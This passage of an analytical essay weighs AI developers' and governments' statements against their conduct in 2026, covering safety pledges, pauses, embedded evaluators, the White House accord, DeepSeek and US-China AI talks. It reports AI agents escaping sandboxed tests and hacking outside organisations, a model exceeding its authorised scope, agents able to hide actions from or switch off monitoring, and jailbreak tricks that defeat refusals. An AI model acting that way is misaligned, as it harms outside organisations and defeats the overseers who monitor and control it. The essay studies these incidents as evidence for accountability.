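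The historical record on area expertise is mixed. The analysts who knew least about South Africa were the quickest to dismiss its test site, and Hsieh's and Whiting's knowledge of China served them well. Yet the experts on the Soviet Union missed the missiles in Cuba. People who know a pattern thoroughly can find it hard to recognise when it breaks, which Smith calls the paradox of expertise. Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over some twenty years and found that specialists did hardly better than well-informed outsiders. The experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst on long-range questions in their own field. Expertise is probably most useful for learning what an actor wants and how it makes decisions, and less useful for judging how likely the actor is to do something new.

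Another remedy is to give policymakers several scenarios instead of one prediction. Kent disliked this because a list of everything an enemy might do is of little help to a planner, and a planner who hears only worst cases will either stop listening or panic. According to Smith, American policymakers have nevertheless asked for alternatives since at least the 1990s. A scenario is more useful with a probability attached. If Kent's board had put the chance of missiles in Cuba at 15 per cent, it would still have wrongly thought them unlikely, but officials would have had a clear reason to send more flights over the island.

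The best evidence that observers can improve comes from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, which scored forecasts against what happened. Tetlock and his colleagues found that about an hour's training in probability made volunteers roughly a tenth more accurate, and that working in teams and averaging the forecasts helped further. Most of the questions had answers within a year, whereas an analyst who forecasts how a new nuclear power will behave over several decades has almost no chance to learn from the result. Analysts can, however, break such a forecast into smaller predictions, such as whether the country will test a missile next year or move warheads to its bases.

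## AI developers' public statements set against their conduct

Companies that build advanced AI often make promises that outsiders can check within months, whereas a forecast of how a new nuclear power will behave may take decades to test. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2026 two American frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Both then paused some of their training and promised to let outsiders examine their work.

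### Several audiences at once

A developer's public statements reach investors, recruits, regulators and rivals at the same time. Investors and ambitious engineers want to hear that progress is fast, while regulators and worried employees want to hear that the company is careful. A developer therefore has reason to overstate both its speed and its caution. It may boast of racing ahead while working carefully in the laboratory, or publish long papers on safety while neglecting safety in its own work.

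Developers' warnings about AI's dangers look less self-serving, but they also advertise a powerful product and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, has warned companies against using safety concerns in this way, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

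A developer's warnings about its models can also hurt its business. In April 2026 Anthropic released its most powerful model, Mythos, only to a few trusted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. On 12 June the American government barred the company from releasing it to foreigners, and lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. If Anthropic's warnings contributed to the ban, they cost it some foreign business, which is a reason to think they were sincere.

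### The first application of costly signals

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI. They used the same four mechanisms as Quek's earlier study and gave examples of each. For instance, a public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands, and a large investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost.

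One of the three case studies in "Decoding Intentions" compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks when it released the model in March 2023. But it had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and the rush among competitors that followed drew attention away from that account. Anthropic had kept its own chatbot, Claude, off the market until others had released something similar. "Decoding Intentions" interprets this delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up early users and revenue. That interpretation is reasonable, but a small company with few servers might have delayed anyway, and nobody outside the company could tell how much revenue it had lost.

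The report soon led to a dispute at OpenAI, where Toner sat on the board. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained to her that the paper was damaging while the FTC was investigating the company. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for what it called a lack of candour. He was back within days, and Toner left the board. Once employees and investors sided with Altman, the non-profit board's power to dismiss him proved a much weaker constraint on OpenAI than it had appeared on paper.

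CSET warned that companies may understand costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintended. A public commitment also constrains a company only if others can detect a breach and will punish it. Most commitments developers have made since 2023 were weak on both counts.

### What the compliance studies measure

In 2023 a group of leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangers and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using their public disclosures. Scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the first six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

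The study's scores measure disclosure, which is only partly a guide to conduct. On protecting unreleased models from theft, the average score was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Those eleven large technology companies probably did something to protect their most valuable software but didn't disclose it, perhaps because a published description would help thieves. The researchers also found that the commitments were often vague and that nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

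At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. These frameworks set out which safeguards a company will apply when its models reach certain capabilities. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with a published framework by March 2025, though not all of them had signed in Seoul. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

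The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. This was the promise that could require a real sacrifice, and they have kept it less well. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or abandoned internal red lines for halting development, according to 민's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026). The institute's reviewers accused the four of "moving the goalposts", WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported.

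The finding was part of the institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, for which seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers.

| Company | Overall grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
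| Mistral | F | No |

Alibaba and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, ranked between Meta and xAI, and Alibaba also did not answer the survey. None of the three lowest-ranked companies answered it. They may be the least careful, but a company that tells reviewers nothing would get a poor grade even if it were careful. Mistral, a French developer that lets people download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach.

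The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) depends on what companies report about themselves. In it, OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research and other outsiders had tested its o3 model, including early versions. This is better evidence than a general assurance because OpenAI named organisations that could contradict it.

Anthropic's grade also shows how far disclosure and conduct can diverge. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes how the company led in five of the six areas, but reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". The Washington Post had reported a possible link, which has not been publicly established, between Anthropic's technology and an American strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used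 the system, and that such a use would not break the company's rules because a human made the final decision. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's technology after a disagreement over AI safety. By accepting that loss, Anthropic gave better evidence than its published policies had that it would keep to the limits in dispute. However, its rules evidently allowed much that outsiders might have assumed they forbade.

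Another kind of index tests the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get round the refusals. This is direct evidence of conduct, but it only covers how the finished product behaves and can miss what happens before release. For example, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test when one of them was still unreleased.

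### Anthropic's pledge and Anthropic's pause

In its safety framework, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

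A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. But a reckless developer could make the same argument, so a company's use of it is little evidence of which type the company is. The withdrawal is better evidence of how binding the original pledge was. Anthropic took some criticism and still came top of the safety index five months later, so breaking the pledge earlier would probably have done it little harm either, which means the pledge never tied its hands tightly in the sense of Fearon's model.

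Still, Anthropic changed its pledge openly, whereas a company that planned to ignore the pledge might have left it in place. Anthropic may take its policies seriously, or its lawyers may have worried about leaving a promise in print that the company no longer intended to keep. Either way, anyone who had relied on the old version to predict what Anthropic would do in 2027 now had to make a new prediction.

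Six months later Anthropic did pause some of its work. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic's models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and had got into the real systems of outside organisations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company announced that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outside contractors or partners and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

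This looks mainly like a response to an incident. Almost any company whose tests had broken into strangers' computers would stop those tests, if only to avoid the legal risk of doing it again. Pausing the training environments went further and suggests real caution, since it slowed work on future models. But the lower-risk training continued, and OpenAI had halted some of its own training that month, which made Anthropic less likely to fall behind. Outsiders can't see how much progress Anthropic lost. The episode does show that the lack of a pledge was a poor guide to whether Anthropic would pause, and a pledge might have been a poor guide too.

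### OpenAI's pauses and an unreleased model

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it quiet for long.

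OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused all training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had barred internet access and used teams of agents to look for ways out of their own restricted environments. The second pause lasted at most eleven days.

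OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training. For three weeks, outsiders had reason to believe training was still paused when it had already resumed. This may not have been deliberate, but observers should verify the end of a pause separately from its beginning. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

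Caution is only one possible motive for these pauses. OpenAI also needed to find out what had gone wrong, and it had reason to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. The FTC was investigating several AI companies, and another break-in would have strengthened any case against OpenAI. The company had a commercial interest in reassuring customers deciding whether to let its agents into their systems. Each of these reasons would have been enough to stop for a week or two.

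Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be cautious or purely commercial. If a cautious developer would pause after an incident 95 per cent of the time and a commercial one 80 per cent, seeing a pause raises the probability that the developer is cautious from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the chance that a commercial developer would pause has to be fairly high when lawsuits are likely.

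The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If a cautious developer would do this 80 per cent of the time and a commercial one 40 per cent, an observer's estimate that OpenAI is cautious would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. OpenAI was giving up revenue from a nearly finished product while its rivals were still releasing theirs. But a commercial developer might also delay an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the product is defective, and OpenAI was still selling the previous version. Outsiders don't know how badly the model failed, so they can't tell whether a careless company would have released it.

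### Evaluators inside the companies

Before September 2026, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. On 12 September Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and give them the same access as employees. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

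This promise was specific and concerned something outsiders could observe, and by December both companies had partly kept it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
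|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, intervention records and flagged behaviour |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Free discussion only with pre-approved employees, and no internal chat |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
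| Right to complain | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms at Anthropic and reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic later conceded more than OpenAI. Giving up its veto is a costly signal, and one of the clearest of the year, because a company that expected damaging findings would be less willing to do so. However, the concession applies only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

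Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is harder to reconcile with its own standards. Anthropic writes that evaluators should be independent, with no equity in the developer and no financial dependence on it. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but an open letter from a group of evaluators argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

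OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow assignments and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with approved employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, which is a weaker promise than Altman's, and didn't mention Altman's.

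The assessors still have serious assignments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, with freedom to set its own priorities, while Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its assessment publicly as essential. That right will let readers tell a clean result from one that OpenAI didn't let Apollo check. If Apollo's four-month pilot began with the announcement, it will end in March 2027.

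In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence, and the employees could have both leaked information and been inconvenient to the company. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the firings will make the evaluators' interviews less useful, whatever OpenAI's reason was.

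Embedded evaluators can establish facts about a developer, such as whether its monitoring works, much as inspectors can count missiles, but they can't inspect what its leaders will decide when a rival is about to overtake them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. A developer will reveal most about its intentions by how it responds when an evaluator reports something that would delay a profitable model.

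### The White House accord and the courts

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check both, and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

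The six signatories included Anthropic, which had the best grade on the Future of Life Institute's index, and SpaceX, whose AI business, xAI, had received a failing grade. This is a case of pooling, in which different types of actor send the same signal. Refusing would have embarrassed any company in front of the president, and signing imposed almost no burden, so the signatures don't help an observer tell a cautious developer from a careless one.

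Nine weeks later, on 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to a deadline of 31 December for forming their internal teams, hiring auditors and announcing a process for controls. They are to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have board committees review their compliance by the same day. In early December, most of the accord had still not been carried out. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun something like the third layer, but they had promised that separately before the accord existed. The dates make the accord a better test, because a company that hasn't hired an auditor by January will be easy to identify.

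The law may deter false statements more than the accord does. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging among other things that its safety promises were deceptive. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, blamed an internal culture that he said put growth before safety, and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports on its failures.

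California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order to change its practices and hand over the profits from them would be more serious. If courts punish misleading safety promises, the promises that remain will be more believable, but there will probably be fewer of them, because a company can avoid the risk by saying less or by writing "will aim to". California's complaint also draws on OpenAI's own admission that some of its agents could switch off monitoring, so a company that expects to be sued may hesitate to publish such findings.

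### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, who also co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. The company became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best on several mathematics and programming tests.

Liang rarely speaks in public. In a July 2024 interview with the outlet 36Kr, he said that DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He thought it might arrive in two, five or ten years. He expected to keep publishing models openly, because the advantage from secrecy would be temporary, and said that the shortage of advanced chips worried him more than money. He was speaking to a Chinese audience, before most foreigners had heard of the company, and probably hoped to attract engineers. The interview is good evidence of ambition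 and of a commitment to openness, which he has largely kept. He said little about what he would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. One of his researchers, Chen Deli, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but that was one employee's opinion, not a policy.

DeepSeek's statements about computing power were narrower than many readers thought. Its technical report on an earlier model, V3, put training at 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The report said this figure left out earlier research and experiments, but much of the press treated it as the full price of building a frontier model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, roughly 24 times as many as the V3 run used. These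 figures suggest that the company is efficient and better equipped than the headlines implied. Outsiders can't see how many chips it has, where it got them despite American export controls, or how much it spends on failed experiments.

DeepSeek's releases are easier to judge. When it released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Companies don't usually admit that their products lag, so the estimate deserves some trust, though a Chinese developer may also understate its progress to avoid alarming Washington. Because DeepSeek publishes its models openly, independent researchers can test them without permission and more thoroughly than they could test closed models. But DeepSeek also can't withdraw a published model or stop users from removing its safeguards,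 which limits its control over how others use the model, whatever its own intentions.

In material published with a Nature paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an OpenAI model from May 2024, and much better with a separate filter for risky conversations. People who download R1 can run it without the filter. The same month, an American government centre, CAISI, reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI serves a rival government, but others could download the model and repeat the test. The results support the claim that DeepSeek put less effort into refusals than its American competitors. They can't show whether DeepSeek tests privately for help with biological weapons or for agents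 that escape control, or whether it would delay a release because of what such tests found.

DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it joined sixteen other Chinese companies in safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance published in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found considerable overlap between the two, for example on testing models for dangers. But DeepSeek had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025, so outsiders had no thresholds to hold it to. Its F on the Future of Life Institute's index reflects this lack of disclosure as well as its conduct. Both a careless company and a careful one that answers mainly to the Chinese government would have reason to ignore an American campaign group's survey.

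None of this shows how DeepSeek would act if it reached a dangerous capability first. As long as it is a few months behind, American developers will usually face the hard decisions first, and DeepSeek can point out that similar models are already on sale. China's 1964 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first was similarly easy to make when it had only a single test device. It would be much stronger evidence if DeepSeek built the leading model, found a serious danger in its own tests and kept the model private.

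## States' declared AI aims set against their means

DeepSeek might not be free to decide whether to keep a dangerous model private, because the Chinese government could order it to publish the model, hide it or hand it over. Governments also control much of what developers depend on, including export licences for chips. A government's aims are harder to read than a company's, because a national plan, a leader's speech and a ministry's decisions can each suggest a different policy.

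### What China's leaders say they want

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The newer AI+ initiative, which the government introduced in 2024, concentrates on putting the technology to use. A detailed version issued in August 2025 calls for the use of smart devices and AI agents by people and businesses to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan adopted the initiative, according to *Des « fondations numériques » à « l’IA partout »* (2026), a briefing from the National University of Singapore.

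President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI should be strongly oriented towards applications and that it brought unprecedented risks. He has since regularly raised AI safety with President Trump. In September 2026 he proposed that China and the United States jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate to keep AI always under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

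Xi gives up little by saying this. A government worried about AI would call for joint safety measures, but so would one that was behind and hoped the leading country would slow down. In October 1964 China proposed a summit on destroying all nuclear weapons, which was similarly convenient because it had the fewest of any nuclear power.

### Chips, money and electricity

China's main shortage is advanced chips. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy under licence, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending his government's export controls, so he had reason to stress how well they worked. But the Chinese government has protested strongly against them, which suggests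 they do some damage.

American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced for 2026 at $650 billion, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years, roughly $18 billion a year, and later said it would spend more. But China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity much faster, so it can run larger numbers of less efficient chips, if it can make them.

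Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its export controls. DeepSeek's own estimate in April was slightly larger, at three to six months. The narrowing doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the gap might have closed faster without them. Chinese developers may have found more efficient methods, rented American chips abroad, or trained their models on the answers of American ones, as American companies allege.

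The gap in published models may also be a poor guide to the next few years. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the United States is still ahead in using AI to automate AI research, where a small lead could grow quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Westerners have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

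### Is China racing for general AI?

The strongest case that China is racing comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. According to the paper, Xi treated frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power at a Politburo session in 2018. From 2020, Beijing and several provinces wrote artificial general intelligence (AGI) into their local programmes. Jamestown describes frontier research and industrial use as two parts of one strategy. Research would give the party its own general AI, while wide use would bring in money and political support. If that is right, widespread use of robots in factories is not evidence against a race. Some of the companies are ambitious too. Brookings names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions to a general lack of interest in AGI, and ChinaTalk describes Chinese researchers who hope to reach it by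 having machines learn from acting in the physical world.

The case that China's priority is industrial use starts with the AI+ plan, which doesn't mention AGI or chips, as the Chinese academic Gong Ke points out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He thinks the government understands the importance of both but cares more about getting AI into production and daily life. Local governments have spent accordingly. Harvard's D3 describes how the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a robot maker, to bring its machines into the local car industry. Brookings argues that Chinese developers compete hard, but not over who reaches AGI first. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading.

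Jamestown finds AGI-linked targets in the same plan, but Gong's reading is stronger. The plan's numerical targets are for adoption, and linking them to AGI requires an inference about where adoption leads. The absence of the word "AGI" is weak evidence by itself, because a government that wanted to avoid alarming Washington would leave it out of a national plan. Such a government, however, would presumably also have stopped Beijing's city government from advertising the same ambition.

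Jamestown's theory has the same weakness as Robert Johnson's "double standard" of 1963, which could explain away almost any Chinese threat. If laboratories and factory robots both count as signs of a race, it is hard to say what evidence would count against one. But the two readings make different predictions about how the government will use scarce resources.

| Evidence | If the government is racing for AGI | If it mainly wants industrial use | So far |
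|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Concentrated on a few frontier laboratories | Spread across provinces and industries | Mostly spread |
| Scarce advanced chips | Reserved for training the largest models | Shared with companies that serve customers | Largely hidden |
| Foreign chips on offer | Bought as fast as possible | Less urgent than building a domestic industry | Few orders for the H200 |
| The best models | Increasingly secret | Published so that businesses can use them | Many still published |

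A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought it would decide the contest with America, would have good reason to buy every H200 it could. Bessent instead reported a "paucity of orders" (third row), which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. That looks like preparation for a long contest. But China may also have feared depending on a supplier that could cut it off, and the fear soon proved justified. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips, including the H200, to China. Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad, which reduced their need to buy them.

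Xi has invoked "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that built China's first nuclear weapons, as a model for technology policy. But by 2025 there was little sign that China was pooling its chips and researchers in a comparable effort to build AGI. The evidence fits a government that mainly promotes the use of AI in industry, lets a few ambitious companies pursue AGI, and could move quickly if one of them came close. In Yarhi-Milo's terms, such a government is closer to an opportunistic state than an expansionist one, and it is hard to identify for the same reason that opportunistic states are.

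It is also uncertain whether the policy of industrial use is working. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of how many firms use AI contradict each other. In one from July 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones, but more of the American organisations had fully put it into operation.

### What Washington says and does

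American officials have been much more open about wanting to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites a congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Back in Washington on 20 November, he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

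The idea of a race seems to come more from Americans than from anyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had almost entirely constructed the story that China is locked in a race for superintelligence. Some of them probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat for their own purposes. For example, a dangerous rival helps a company argue for lighter regulation or a larger contract.

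The government's conduct has been less consistent than its slogans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which a government determined to win would hardly have made. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a split among Trump's officials over the issue, between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling chips, and Bessent, who was more hawkish. Trump said he wanted to sell only older chips, but added that China would make its own if America sold it none.

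Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing threatened countermeasures.

Chip controls are poor evidence of what Washington would do with its lead. A government that wanted to dominate others would try to hold China back, but so would one that wanted time to make its own systems safe. Only the second would use that time to slow down. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, while the administration got six companies to sign a voluntary accord and Trump refused to slow AI development. In 2025 the administration had dismissed most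 of the federal employees who worked on AI, including AI safety, when it tried to remove all recently hired staff. None of this rules out caution later, but so far the government has mostly used its powers to keep the lead.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments had talked about AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted relief from export controls. The talks had little direct result, but in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

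Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, which AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes as the end of a two-year freeze. Bessent said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). If he meant it, a smaller lead may make the United States less willing to talk.

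At their September summit the leaders formally set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both include a promise of a further exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

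The meeting produced two announcements and no published text on AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or when work on them would start. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that this agreement does not appear in any of the written statements. Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue or of any exchange of testing methods.

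Bessent described the military agreement in three ways during one interview. He said first that humans had to be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI was not to be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. The last version would allow a general to start an operation and leave the choice of targets to machines. In the Chinese account of the meeting, as Global Times gives it, Xi called for human control of AI in general, with no mention of the armed forces in that connection. In the same city that day, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. They could evidently agree on a text when they wanted one, so the lack of one on military AI suggests that the understanding is still loose.

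The armed forces also have reasons to want the opposite. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He agreed that commanders could come to rely on a machine's advice in wartime unless someone set clear limits beforehand.

The incident channel will be a better test of each government's intentions than the guardrails, because it requires both to act domestically. The consultant Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. He also expects the channel to need technical staff. An American reporting law would be a concession by Trump, who has opposed regulation, and China would have to admit failures by its own companies. If neither government has taken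 these steps by mid-2027, it will be reasonable to conclude that the channel was mainly for show.

### Companies as arms of the state

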